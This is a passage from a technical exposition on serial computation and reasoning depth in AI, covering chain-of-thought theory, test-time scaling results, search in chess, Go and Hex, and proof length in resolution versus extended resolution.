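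William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal used this to show that one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of the numbers grows only with log n. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a tighter limit for networks that use a fixed number of digits and round after every addition. These networks stay within AC⁰ because a running total eventually stops rising, so they cannot even compute parity on long enough inputs. For example, a 16-bit format common in AI cannot represent any number between 256 and 258, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again.

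Both limits concern inputs that grow without bound while the network's depth stays fixed. A large language model has dozens of layers, and combining a thousand shuffles in pairs takes only ten rounds. If each round used two layers, a 60-layer network would have enough depth for about a billion shuffles. The theorems therefore do not rule out a real model tracking the cups in one pass, although it might never learn to. Rule 110 is a more serious obstacle because, once the automaton has run long enough, the best known methods need far more rounds than a model has layers.

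### Writing a result and reading it back

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a language model writes and then reads back before it answers. Li and colleagues proved that it removes the limit on depth. For any family of circuits with T(n) gates, where T is a polynomial, constant-depth transformers can give the same outputs after a chain of thought of length proportional to T(n).

The construction uses one token for each gate. Take a circuit with two inputs, in which gate 3 reverses input 1 and gate 4 is an AND of input 2 and gate 3. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the network starts with the text "0 1". For each position, its weights store the type of the next gate and the positions of that gate's inputs. At the second position the next gate is a NOT, so attention fetches the 0 at position 1, the rest of the layer reverses it, and the network writes 1. At the third position the next gate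 is an AND, so attention fetches the tokens at positions 2 and 3. Both are 1, so the network writes 1, which is the circuit's output.

Each pass does only a small amount of work. The computation gains depth because each pass writes its result into the text, where the next pass can use it as input. A million-gate circuit therefore needs about a million passes, but no more layers than a two-gate circuit. Li and colleagues say this explains an earlier finding that prompting a model to write a row of dots before its answer works no better than asking for the answer directly. The dots take up as many passes as a real chain of thought but contain no partial results.

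Very short chains don't help either, at least in theory. A chain of log₂ n tokens, each 0 or 1, has only n possible values. A shallow circuit can check all n in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the network would have generated.

The weights encode the circuit's wiring, and Li and colleagues allow a different network for every input length, so the theorem does not provide one set of weights that can compute everything. Someone still has to find the circuit and build it into the weights, just as someone has to find the program that a universal machine runs. A single network could avoid needing new weights for each circuit by reading the circuit's description from its input and evaluating it, which is the circuit value problem.

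That problem was one of four that Li and colleagues used to test the theory. They trained small transformers from scratch, with up to a million batches of 64 new examples each. In one condition, the network learned to answer immediately, and in another it learned to write out partial results, such as the arrangement of five objects after each permutation. Since a chain of thought also gives the network more information to learn from, they added a "hint" condition, in which the network learned to predict the same partial results at earlier positions but could not read them back.

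| Task | Shortcut for parallel work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers modulo 7 | Yes | Shallow networks did well with hints at moderate lengths, and better with a chain of thought |
| Composing permutations of five objects | Only with growing depth | About 20% without a chain of thought, which is chance; high accuracy with one |
| Squaring a number repeatedly, modulo a prime | None that the networks found | Hard to learn without a chain of thought; one layer was enough with one |
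| Circuit value problem | None, if P differs from NC | A chain of thought helped greatly, most of all in shallow networks |

The hint condition is the most informative part of the experiment because the networks with hints were trained on the same partial results as those with a chain of thought. The difference between them therefore came mainly from being able to write a result down and use it again.

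Cryptographers believe that squaring a number a million times, modulo a large number with two unknown prime factors, takes about a million sequential steps. Someone who knows the factors can first reduce the enormous exponent and then needs far fewer multiplications. Li and colleagues tested their networks on repeated squaring with a prime modulus, for which the same shortcut is available, and they acknowledge that their task does not quite meet the conditions for hardness. The networks' failures therefore show only that the shortcut is hard to learn.

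Being able to represent a chain of thought is also different from being able to learn one. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proved that the usual training method finds weights that let a simplified one-layer transformer track permutations step by step. How far this skill extends beyond the training lengths depends on the task. If only one action leads from one given state to another, as when turning a dial, training on short chains is enough for the network to handle much longer ones. With five cups, 24 different shuffles take the ball from the second position to the fourth, and this ambiguity weakens the network's attention to the relevant step. The skill then extends only to some constant multiple of the training length. Huang and colleagues got further by repeatedly training the network on its own solutions,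 which doubled the length it could handle each time.

### Whether a long chain is a new procedure

A chain of thought repeats the same elementary step, a pass through the network, without changing the weights. A long enough chain can track the cups through any number of shuffles. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no single pass through a network of fixed depth can do this, just as no single AND gate can add two numbers. Repeating an operation can produce results that one application cannot, provided that each repetition starts from the result of the previous one.

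The strategy can change, however. A network that has to answer at once must use whatever fits into its layers, such as a guess or a pattern in the input. If it may write first, the same network can follow the ball one shuffle at a time. By Pylyshyn's test these are different procedures, because the number of passes grows with the number of shuffles only when the network writes first. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, people supplied the strategy by designing the partial results for training. More room to write helps a model in use only if its weights already contain such a strategy.

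Voting among many copies cannot replace the chain. A majority vote over one-pass answers is still a constant-depth computation, because it only adds a majority gate at the end. The copies could instead guess whole chains at random. A thousand people could check a guessed chain in parallel, each comparing one line with the next, but a random list of the ball's thousand positions has about a 10⁻⁶⁹⁹ chance of being correct.

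### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues extend this theory to machine learning in general. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, more parallel computation is not enough and progress requires more serial computation. They criticize the usual practice of reporting the size of a computation as a single number, which treats width and depth as interchangeable.

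Several measurements fit this hypothesis. On four collections of mathematics problems, longer chains of thought beat majority voting among shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. On a set of graduate-level science questions, voting levelled off while longer reasoning kept helping until it filled the model's context window. In a simulated task of controlling a humanoid body, a network of eight layers with a width of 256 outperformed one of four layers with a width of 4,096. However, majority voting makes poor use of parallel attempts, and comparing longer chains with parallel attempts selected by a good verifier would be a harder test.

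Adding steps does not always add depth. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network behind such a model is limited to TC⁰, under certain conditions the whole process is too, even with infinitely many steps. Each step refines an estimate of the same fixed-size output, and the estimates soon stop changing much. One image generator stopped improving after about 300 steps. The proof assumes a well-trained network and an output whose complexity doesn't grow with the problem, so it may not apply to other designs.

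Liu and colleagues state two limits to the hypothesis that matter in practice. The theory is about the worst case, so a parallel method may solve most instances that people meet, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Colliding billiard balls can imitate any computer, so predicting their exact positions is inherently serial if any problem in P is. But an engineer who wants the pressure of a gas uses a short formula, without tracking any molecules. Liu and colleagues add that for problems outside P, the exponential amount of work is a bigger obstacle than having to do it in sequence.

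The claim about mathematics questions is the weakest of the paper's examples. The paper points out that a school arithmetic problem can be written as a graph of dependent operations, and that evaluating such graphs is P-complete. But P-completeness describes how difficulty grows in graphs of unlimited size. A problem with six operations fits easily into the layers of a large model, and the hard part is probably working out which operations to perform.

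Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, applies a similar argument to AI agents that watch a long stream of events. In one of his tests, a network reads a short program whose instructions may skip ahead, so it must work through the earlier instructions to know whether a later one runs. Transformers failed abruptly as the programs grew longer, while a one-layer LSTM, an older design that updates its memory after every token, kept working on much longer programs. Keiblinger also argues that a chain of thought only partly solves the problem, because the model still has to read the whole stream correctly before it can write anything useful. He tested small networks on tasks designed for the purpose, so the results show that the limit exists but not how often it affects large models.

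### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In the proof by Li and colleagues, every token in the chain is a correct partial result. Real models write chains that contain mistakes and digressions, which also become input to later passes. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which this makes longer reasoning worse.

Their simplest questions begin with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking how many fruits there are, which is always two. One to five distracting items come in between, either statements about probabilities or fragments of computer code. They wrote 2,500 questions with each type of distraction and varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they asked for more or less thinking and stated a limit in tokens. In the natural set-up, they sampled five answers to each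 question without mentioning length and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all the questions correctly with little or no reasoning. When it reasoned at length in the controlled set-up, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent on the probability version and to about 80 per cent on the code version. OpenAI's o3 was steadier and improved with more reasoning on the code version. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent on questions with five probability statements, but only in the natural set-up.

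The natural set-up provides weaker evidence because the model determines the length, so an answer may be long because the reasoning has already gone wrong. DeepSeek-R1's large drop may therefore show that its mistakes lead to long answers, rather than the reverse. The decline in Claude Opus 4 is more convincing, since Gema and colleagues set the limits themselves. The results also differed between set-ups on their logic puzzles, where several models did better when asked to reason for longer, although their longer answers in the natural set-up tended to be less accurate.

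The reasoning texts suggest that the models got the fruit questions wrong by trying to use every piece of information. They often reached the simple answer partway through, then returned to the distractions. When Gema and colleagues worded the distractions as famous paradoxes, o3 did better with more distractions, perhaps because the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise. In both cases the model had enough steps but followed the wrong strategy. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so these failures are real but come from questions designed to cause them.

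Longer reasoning also does little to help a model answer a question that depends on a fact it doesn't have. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more reasoning can even reduce accuracy on such questions. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's date of birth can't deduce it, and longer reasoning may make a wrong date look better supported.

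Training also affects whether longer reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested a model that answers questions about sound. Without training, the model got much worse when it reasoned for longer, and after ordinary reinforcement learning the effect of longer reasoning was erratic. When the training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning and penalised needless length, accuracy rose to a peak of 77.1 per cent at only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. Training changed the weights, so the trained model is a different program that makes better use of the same kind of steps.

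### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long reasoning began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles whose length they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks and taking people across a river in a small boat. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers at each level of difficulty and let most of the models write up to 64,000 tokens.

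On easy puzzles, models without a long chain of thought matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and on hard ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although most of their allowance was unused. Giving the models an explicit method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help, even though they then only had to follow it.

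Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he wrote largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the experiment's design. The river puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, so the models were marked as failing puzzles that cannot be solved. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for 12 disks fits in 64,000 tokens, but the solution for 13 does not. Lawsen also quoted a model that broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

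Shojaee and colleagues later removed the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. They replied that running out of room to write could not explain the remaining failures, because accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, after only a few hundred tokens of moves. On the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made valid moves only up to the fourth.

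Lawsen calculates that a model with 99.9 per cent accuracy per token has less than a 0.005 per cent chance of writing 10,000 tokens without error, so a gradual build-up of errors could look like a sudden loss of ability. But a constant error rate does not fit the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50 with 12 disks. One error every 50 moves would spoil nearly half of all 31-move solutions, yet the model solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. Removing randomness from the choice of tokens did not help DeepSeek-R1 either. It solved no eight-disk puzzles that way, compared with 18.2 per cent with the usual random choice.

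Shojaee and colleagues make the stronger case about carrying out a long procedure, but Lawsen is right that this is different from knowing the procedure. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is short and very familiar, and an ordinary computer can run it to perform the 32,767 moves for 15 disks. The model and computer together solve the puzzle because the long chain of moves runs on hardware that almost never makes a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues excluded such tools to measure the model's own reasoning, so their results don't show a limit on what a model with a computer can do.

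Those models are now old, and GPT-6 Astra's Lean proofs of Erdős problems show that models can produce much longer chains of correct steps than the puzzle results might suggest. The two are not directly comparable, because a model working in Lean can find out which step failed and repair it, while the puzzle test counted the first illegal move as a failure.

### Memory

Long chains also need memory, some much more than others. Someone following the ball under the cups has to remember only its present position, so a thousand shuffles take no more memory than ten. The position of ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi fits into 16 bits, although the solution takes 1,023 moves. In the circuit construction of Li and colleagues, by contrast, the last gate may need the output of the first, so you can't safely discard any partial result without checking whether a later gate uses it.

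A standard transformer keeps the whole text of its chain, whether or not later steps need it, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. When the text no longer fits in the context window, which is the most the model can read in one pass, the surrounding software has to delete or summarise some of it. If the software removes a partial result that a later step needs, the model has to work it out again or guess.

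This software can have a large effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small interactive games that come without instructions. A player must discover each game's rules and aim by trying things, and must remember what it has learned. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, software that treats every company's models alike, and 99.9 per cent with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

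The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models. Both tests used the same model weights, so the 37-point gap came from a change in the software that runs the model, not from additional training. How the software used the model therefore explains nearly all of Astra's shortfall with the Standard harness, although the two scores alone cannot separate the effect of better memory from that of any extra reasoning the second harness may have allowed.

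## Deeper search in board games

Chess allows a cleaner comparison than the two tests of Astra, because a researcher can change how much a program searches without changing anything else. The program can examine a hundred positions before each move, or a hundred thousand, with the same weights and rules.

### Minimax search

A minimax program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on down to a fixed depth. It scores the positions at the bottom with an evaluation function, which in the simplest programs only counts pieces, and then works back up the tree. It takes the highest score at positions where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply.

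Suppose a chess program playing White can take a pawn with the queen or bring out a knight. Black can answer the capture with a move that traps the queen, then take the queen on the next turn. If a pawn counts as 1 and a queen as 9, searches of one, two and three half-moves (moves by one player) all score the capture at +1, and the program plays it. A search of four half-moves includes the loss of the queen and scores the capture at −8, so the program, running the same code, brings out the knight instead.

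A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so a search of four half-moves covers about 810,000 positions and a search of six covers about 729 million. A machine a thousand times faster can search about two half-moves further ahead. Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer while examining fewer positions. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it skips the other replies to that move. At best, this reduces the number of positions to about its square root, so a thousandfold gain in speed adds about four half-moves.

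IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with deep alpha-beta search and a hand-written evaluation function. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) recounts that the leading program Stockfish began the same way, and that its designers' knowledge of chess came to limit its strength. Later versions score positions with a small neural network but still use alpha-beta search.

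### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search examines promising moves more deeply than others. In the version Google DeepMind developed for its program AlphaZero, a neural network takes in a position and produces a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Each search adds one position to a tree. The program starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, until it reaches a position that it has not evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program includes the result in the average for every move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. After the last search, it plays the move that it has visited most often. The score of a move a is

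score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, P(a) is the move's probability under the policy, n(a) is its number of visits, and N is the number of searches made from the position, with a minimum of 1. The constant c controls how readily the program tries rarely visited moves.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a move that appears to win a pawn until search finds a dangerous reply. Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 80 per cent to the capture and 20 per cent to a quiet move, the exploration constant c is 1.5, and unvisited moves start with an estimated value Q of zero.

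| Search | Score of capture | Score of quiet move | Position evaluated | Value for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.30 | After the capture | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.30 | After the capture and the dangerous reply | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.42 | One half-move further along that line | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.52 | After the quiet move | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | One half-move further along that line | +0.2 |

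The capture's average value falls from +0.5 to −0.3 in three searches, and the program switches to searching the quiet move. If later searches keep returning the same values, the quiet move gets 86 of the first 100 visits and the program plays it. Independent attempts, the kind that pass@k counts, could not correct the network in this way because they would keep choosing the capture four times out of five.

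### One network at five search budgets

Braun trained a chess network with 6.32 million weights on eight graphics cards for two and a half days, at a rental cost of $43.20. He then fixed the weights and played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, varying the number of searches per move between matches. He reports the results as Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

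| Searches per move | Parallel leaves | Elo rating | Gain over the row above | Expected score against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | – | 1,658 | – | – |
| 100 | 1 | 2,456 | 798 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,925 | 469 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 3,114 | 189 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 16 | 3,251 | 137 | 69% |

In chess, search raised a network's rating by 1,593 points without changing its weights. Repeating the same operations can therefore turn a mediocre player into one far stronger than any human.

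The gains shrink as the budget grows. Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, so the last two gains may be equal, but both are clearly smaller than the 469-point gain before them. Braun also played each budget against a second Stockfish setting. Measured against the easier opponents, the gains for the three tenfold increases are 495, 245 and 179 points. Draws may explain part of the slowdown, because they pull scores towards 50 per cent. At the largest budget, 56 of the 100 games against the stronger opponent were draws.

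The number of parallel leaves, meaning searches in progress at once within the same tree, also rose. Parallel searches choose their paths without one another's results, so they are less well informed than sequential ones. With 1,000 searches a move, going from one leaf to 16 shortened a match from about 18 minutes to under two and lowered the rating by 45 points, which is within the margin of error. With only 100 searches a move, the same change lowered the rating by about 235 points. Braun gives a rough average loss of 6.4 points per doubling of leaves, or about 26 points for 16 leaves. Parallelism therefore probably explains little of the slowdown, though Braun cautions that the curve does not isolate the effect of search depth.

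### Better judgment or more search

Braun also trained a much smaller network, with about 470,000 weights, on positions and search results saved from the larger one's training. This is called distillation. The small network rated 2,697 with 10,000 searches a move and 2,873 with 100,000. The larger network had already reached 2,925 with 1,000, so the small one needed about a hundred times as much search to come close. (Against the opponent that the small network faced, the larger one rated 2,823 with 1,000 searches, which would make the factor nearer 50.)

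A smaller network also evaluates positions faster, but not by enough to make up the difference in strength. In an earlier comparison, a student network 13 times smaller than its teacher ran only about three times as many searches in the same time, and it was still 166 points weaker with those extra searches.

According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, which then had a handwritten evaluation function, examined 70 million. AlphaZero won their 100-game match without losing a game. The difference in computation was smaller than the 875-fold difference in positions, because AlphaZero's network did far more arithmetic on each one. AlphaZero spent a larger share of its computation than Stockfish did on judging positions rather than generating them.

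Search may not make up for poor evaluation of positions, even with as much computation as is practical. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested four general-purpose strategies, two of them with search, at the connection game Hex. On a 13 × 13 board, all four scored zero against KataHex, a neural-network program specialised for Hex.

### Trading training for search in Hex

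In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex because board size sets the difficulty. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots, and had the snapshots play one another.

Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute raised playing strength by about 500 Elo points. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones then varied the number of searches per move on the 9 × 9 board from 1 to 512. A network trained with ten times as much compute reached the same playing strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. For example, it could match with 10 searches per move what the less trained network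 achieved with 150.

Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. He explains that search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Extra search is more efficient for someone who plays a single game, while the computation used in training can be spread over millions of games. The exchange is limited because search can't fall below one evaluation per move, and because each snapshot's strength levelled off as its search grew.

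In Hex, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Jones points out that the same result occurs in a very simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. Jones suggests that each Hex player may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and whoever picks the better strategy wins.

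If Jones is right, extra compute in Hex amounts to more random draws from the same distribution. But his model fits the results only approximately. Drawing ten times as many numbers adds exactly 400 Elo points, which means a 91 per cent chance of winning, while the 500 points he measured imply 95 per cent. Many other mechanisms could produce similar win rates, and Jones says the evidence doesn't yet rule out coincidence.

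He also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have shown that a network had learned some key idea, and found none. A smooth curve is weak evidence that the networks learned no such ideas, because an average over many games can hide many small jumps.

Jones warned that the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that play improved steadily with network size in Connect Four and Pentago, but in checkers and Oware it improved and then got worse as the networks grew. Networks trained with different settings played Oware better, so these had not reached perfect play. In checkers and Oware, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions appear unusually often in training. The larger networks became more accurate on these unimportant positions and less accurate on the early ones that decide the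 game. Extra computation can therefore make a player worse if the training data contain too many unimportant positions.

### Plans that look like new ideas

Strong search programs sometimes make moves that experts describe as original. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol and astonished commentators with move 37 of their second game. Its policy network, trained on human games, estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in 10,000.

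The selection formula explains how a program can arrive at such a move. For an unvisited move, the second term of the score is c × P × √N. With c at 1.5 and a probability of one in 10,000, this is 0.0015 after 100 searches and 0.15 after a million. The program would almost certainly never try the move in a small search, but with enough searches it may try the move and find that it works. It uses the same operations in both cases, even though the plan it finds may be new to everyone watching.

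A person who had found that move might also work out why it was good and use the reason in other games. The program's search tree contains only positions, visit counts and averages, and is discarded when the game ends. If the weights stay fixed, the program needs just as much search to find a similar idea in the next game.

### Turning search into judgment

Training can preserve what a search finds. In AlphaZero's method, the program plays against itself and records how many visits each move received. Training then adjusts the policy to match the visit counts, and the value to predict who won. In the refuted capture example, the policy initially gave the capture 80 per cent, but the search gave it only 14 of 100 visits. Training therefore moves the policy towards 14 per cent, and the next search in a similar position starts with the quiet move as the most probable move.

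Repeating this cycle can build up a lot of knowledge. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero worked out joseki, the standard corner openings that Go players study, and favoured different ones at different stages. This reminded human players of how they had learned these openings themselves, and the book remarks that it is hard not to see the program as a person.

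As with any training run, the network at the end is a different program from the one at the start, which supports the view that more compute changes the procedure. But the cycle has diminishing returns. When Braun continued training his network, its average rating was only three points higher in the second half of a nine-hour period than in the first.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can learn to reproduce the results of a search. They had the chess engine Stockfish score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which would have taken a single copy about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict the scores. To choose a move, the trained network scores each legal move once and picks the best, without examining the opponent's replies.

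| Player | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero, 400 searches a move | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | 2,292 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 searches a move | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer, no search | 2,299 |
| Stockfish, the setting that scored the moves | 2,711 |

The transformer finished 412 points below its teacher, so it learned a useful part of the search but not all of it. Memorised positions can't explain its success on the test puzzles, because it solved 95.4 per cent of them and only 1.3 per cent of their starting positions had appeared in training.

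Ruoss and colleagues call their network's play grandmaster level because it rated 2,895 in fast online games against people. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think the evidence doesn't justify that label, since online ratings run well above those from ordinary tournaments and nobody has tested such networks in slow games. They also took a network trained on search results and trained it further by self-play without search. It then solved 94.9 per cent of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9 per cent, but its playing strength changed little. In the newly solved puzzles, the original network had already given the winning move a fair probability.

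### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without search might rely entirely on patterns, or it might have learned to look ahead during a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

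The network stores a set of numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely the correct move became. Replacing the numbers for the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply typically cut a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent, compared with about 37 per cent for the most important of the unrelated squares. They could also read that future move from the network's internal numbers with 92 per cent accuracy. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

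Training on the results of an external search therefore produced a network that looks ahead somewhat internally. By the definitions used here, the elementary step is still one pass through a network, but the program and the strategy it follows within the pass have both changed. The network has only 15 layers, so it can't look ahead indefinitely.

Leela's internal look-ahead does not always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers ranked the correct move first but the last layers replaced it, usually with a safer move. Reducing the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so checking one half-move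 ahead would have exposed most of the mistakes. The full program found the solutions when given enough external search. Search and trained judgment are therefore still partly complementary, even in a network that learned from search.

### Beyond exact rules

Chess, Go and Hex suit search unusually well. The rules determine exactly which position follows each move, both players see the whole board, the list of legal moves is short, and nobody disputes the result. A program that plans a journey or a business strategy must predict the consequences of each step, and its errors accumulate. Deeper search may then make its choices worse, by finding plans that look good only because the predictions are wrong. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the opponents infer about hidden cards, so a program can't judge a position from the visible cards alone.

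Formal proof is closer to chess, because the rules are exact and a computer can check the result. But a mathematician may introduce any definition or intermediate claim, so there is no short list of possible next steps. Braun's curve is good evidence that search can greatly improve a fixed program when the program can test its choices quickly and exactly. It provides little evidence about subjects such as biology, where testing a choice may take weeks.

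Even in Hex, some results come from proof rather than from searching positions. One such result is that the first player wins with perfect play. A finished game always has exactly one winner, and an extra stone never harms its owner. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow the same method. Both players would win, which is impossible. This argument covers every board size, whereas a tree search could establish the result for only one size at a time, and each larger board would take far more work.

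## Definitions and lemmas that shorten the work

The proof that the first player wins at Hex takes one paragraph and covers boards far too large for any computer to search. A good abstraction, meaning a new definition, lemma or reusable subroutine, can save more steps than any computer could perform. Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, provides exact examples.

### Resolution and the pigeonhole principle

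Resolution is a proof method with a single rule. It works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative is a true-or-false variable or the negation of one. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, the rule merges the two clauses and drops that variable. From "A or B" and "not-A or C" it gives "B or C", because B must hold if A is false and C must hold if A is true. To prove that a set of clauses is contradictory, a program applies the rule until it derives the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so cannot be true. Every contradictory set can be proved contradictory this way.

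The pigeonhole principle is that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with at most one in each. A resolution proof assumes that they do fit and derives a contradiction. Each pair of a pigeon and a hole has a variable, which is true if that pigeon is in that hole. For each pigeon, one clause requires it to be in at least one hole. For each hole and each pair of pigeons, one clause requires at least one of the pair not to be in that hole. Three pigeons and two holes give nine clauses, three about pigeons and six about holes.

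In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of the shortest resolution proof of this contradiction grows exponentially with n. Even a program that guessed every step correctly, and so needed no search, could not write out the proof for a large n.

One fairly simple resolution proof derives, for every k and every choice of n − k + 1 holes, the statement that at least one of the first k pigeons is in one of those holes. Each statement is true because the remaining k − 1 holes are too few for k pigeons. When k is 1, the statement is the clause for the first pigeon. When k is n + 1, there are no holes left, so it is the empty clause. Every subset of the holes gets one statement, so there are 2ⁿ statements, and the whole proof takes n(n + 3) × 2ⁿ⁻² steps. *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* explains that, by Haken's theorem, proofs of about this length are close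 to the best possible. The proof is long because a clause can mention only particular pigeons and holes, so resolution has to show separately for each subset what a person would say once, that k pigeons need k holes.

### Cook's definitions

Extended resolution adds one rule, which lets the prover introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a combination of existing ones. In 1976 Stephen Cook used this rule to reduce the pigeonhole problem with n holes to the problem with n − 1.

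Suppose somebody claims to have put pigeons 0 to n into holes 1 to n. Take away pigeon n and hole n. If another pigeon was in hole n, move it to the hole that pigeon n has just left. There are now n pigeons in n − 1 holes, still with at most one in each. Cook's new variable x′(p, h) means that pigeon p is in hole h after this change, and he defined it in terms of the old variables:

x′(p, h) = x(p, h) or (x(n, h) and x(p, n))

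Each new variable represents pigeon p being in hole h in the smaller problem, which is true if p was already in h, or if pigeon n was in h and p was in hole n. Ordinary resolution steps then derive all the clauses of the smaller problem for the new variables. The proof repeats this until two pigeons have to share one hole, and two more steps give the empty clause.

In *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022) found that Cook's proof adds n⁴/4 + 7n³/6 + n²/4 − 2n/3 clauses. They also built a shorter proof in a somewhat stronger system, using extra variables to express "at most one pigeon per hole" more briefly.

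| Holes | Steps in the resolution proof above | Clauses added by Cook's proof | Clauses added by Grosof and colleagues' proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 320 | 305 | 220 |
| 10 | 33,280 | 3,685 | 2,092 |
| 20 | 121 million | 49,420 | 18,307 |
| 50 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 million | 301,702 |
| 100 | 3.3 × 10³³ | 26.2 million | 2.5 million |

The columns are not exactly comparable, because one added clause can stand for a chain of resolution steps. But even at 400 steps per clause, Cook's proof for 100 holes has only about 10¹⁰ steps. A machine performing 10¹⁵ steps a second would finish it in a fraction of a millisecond, but would take about 100 billion years to finish the resolution proof. A machine a thousand times faster would still take about 100 million years.

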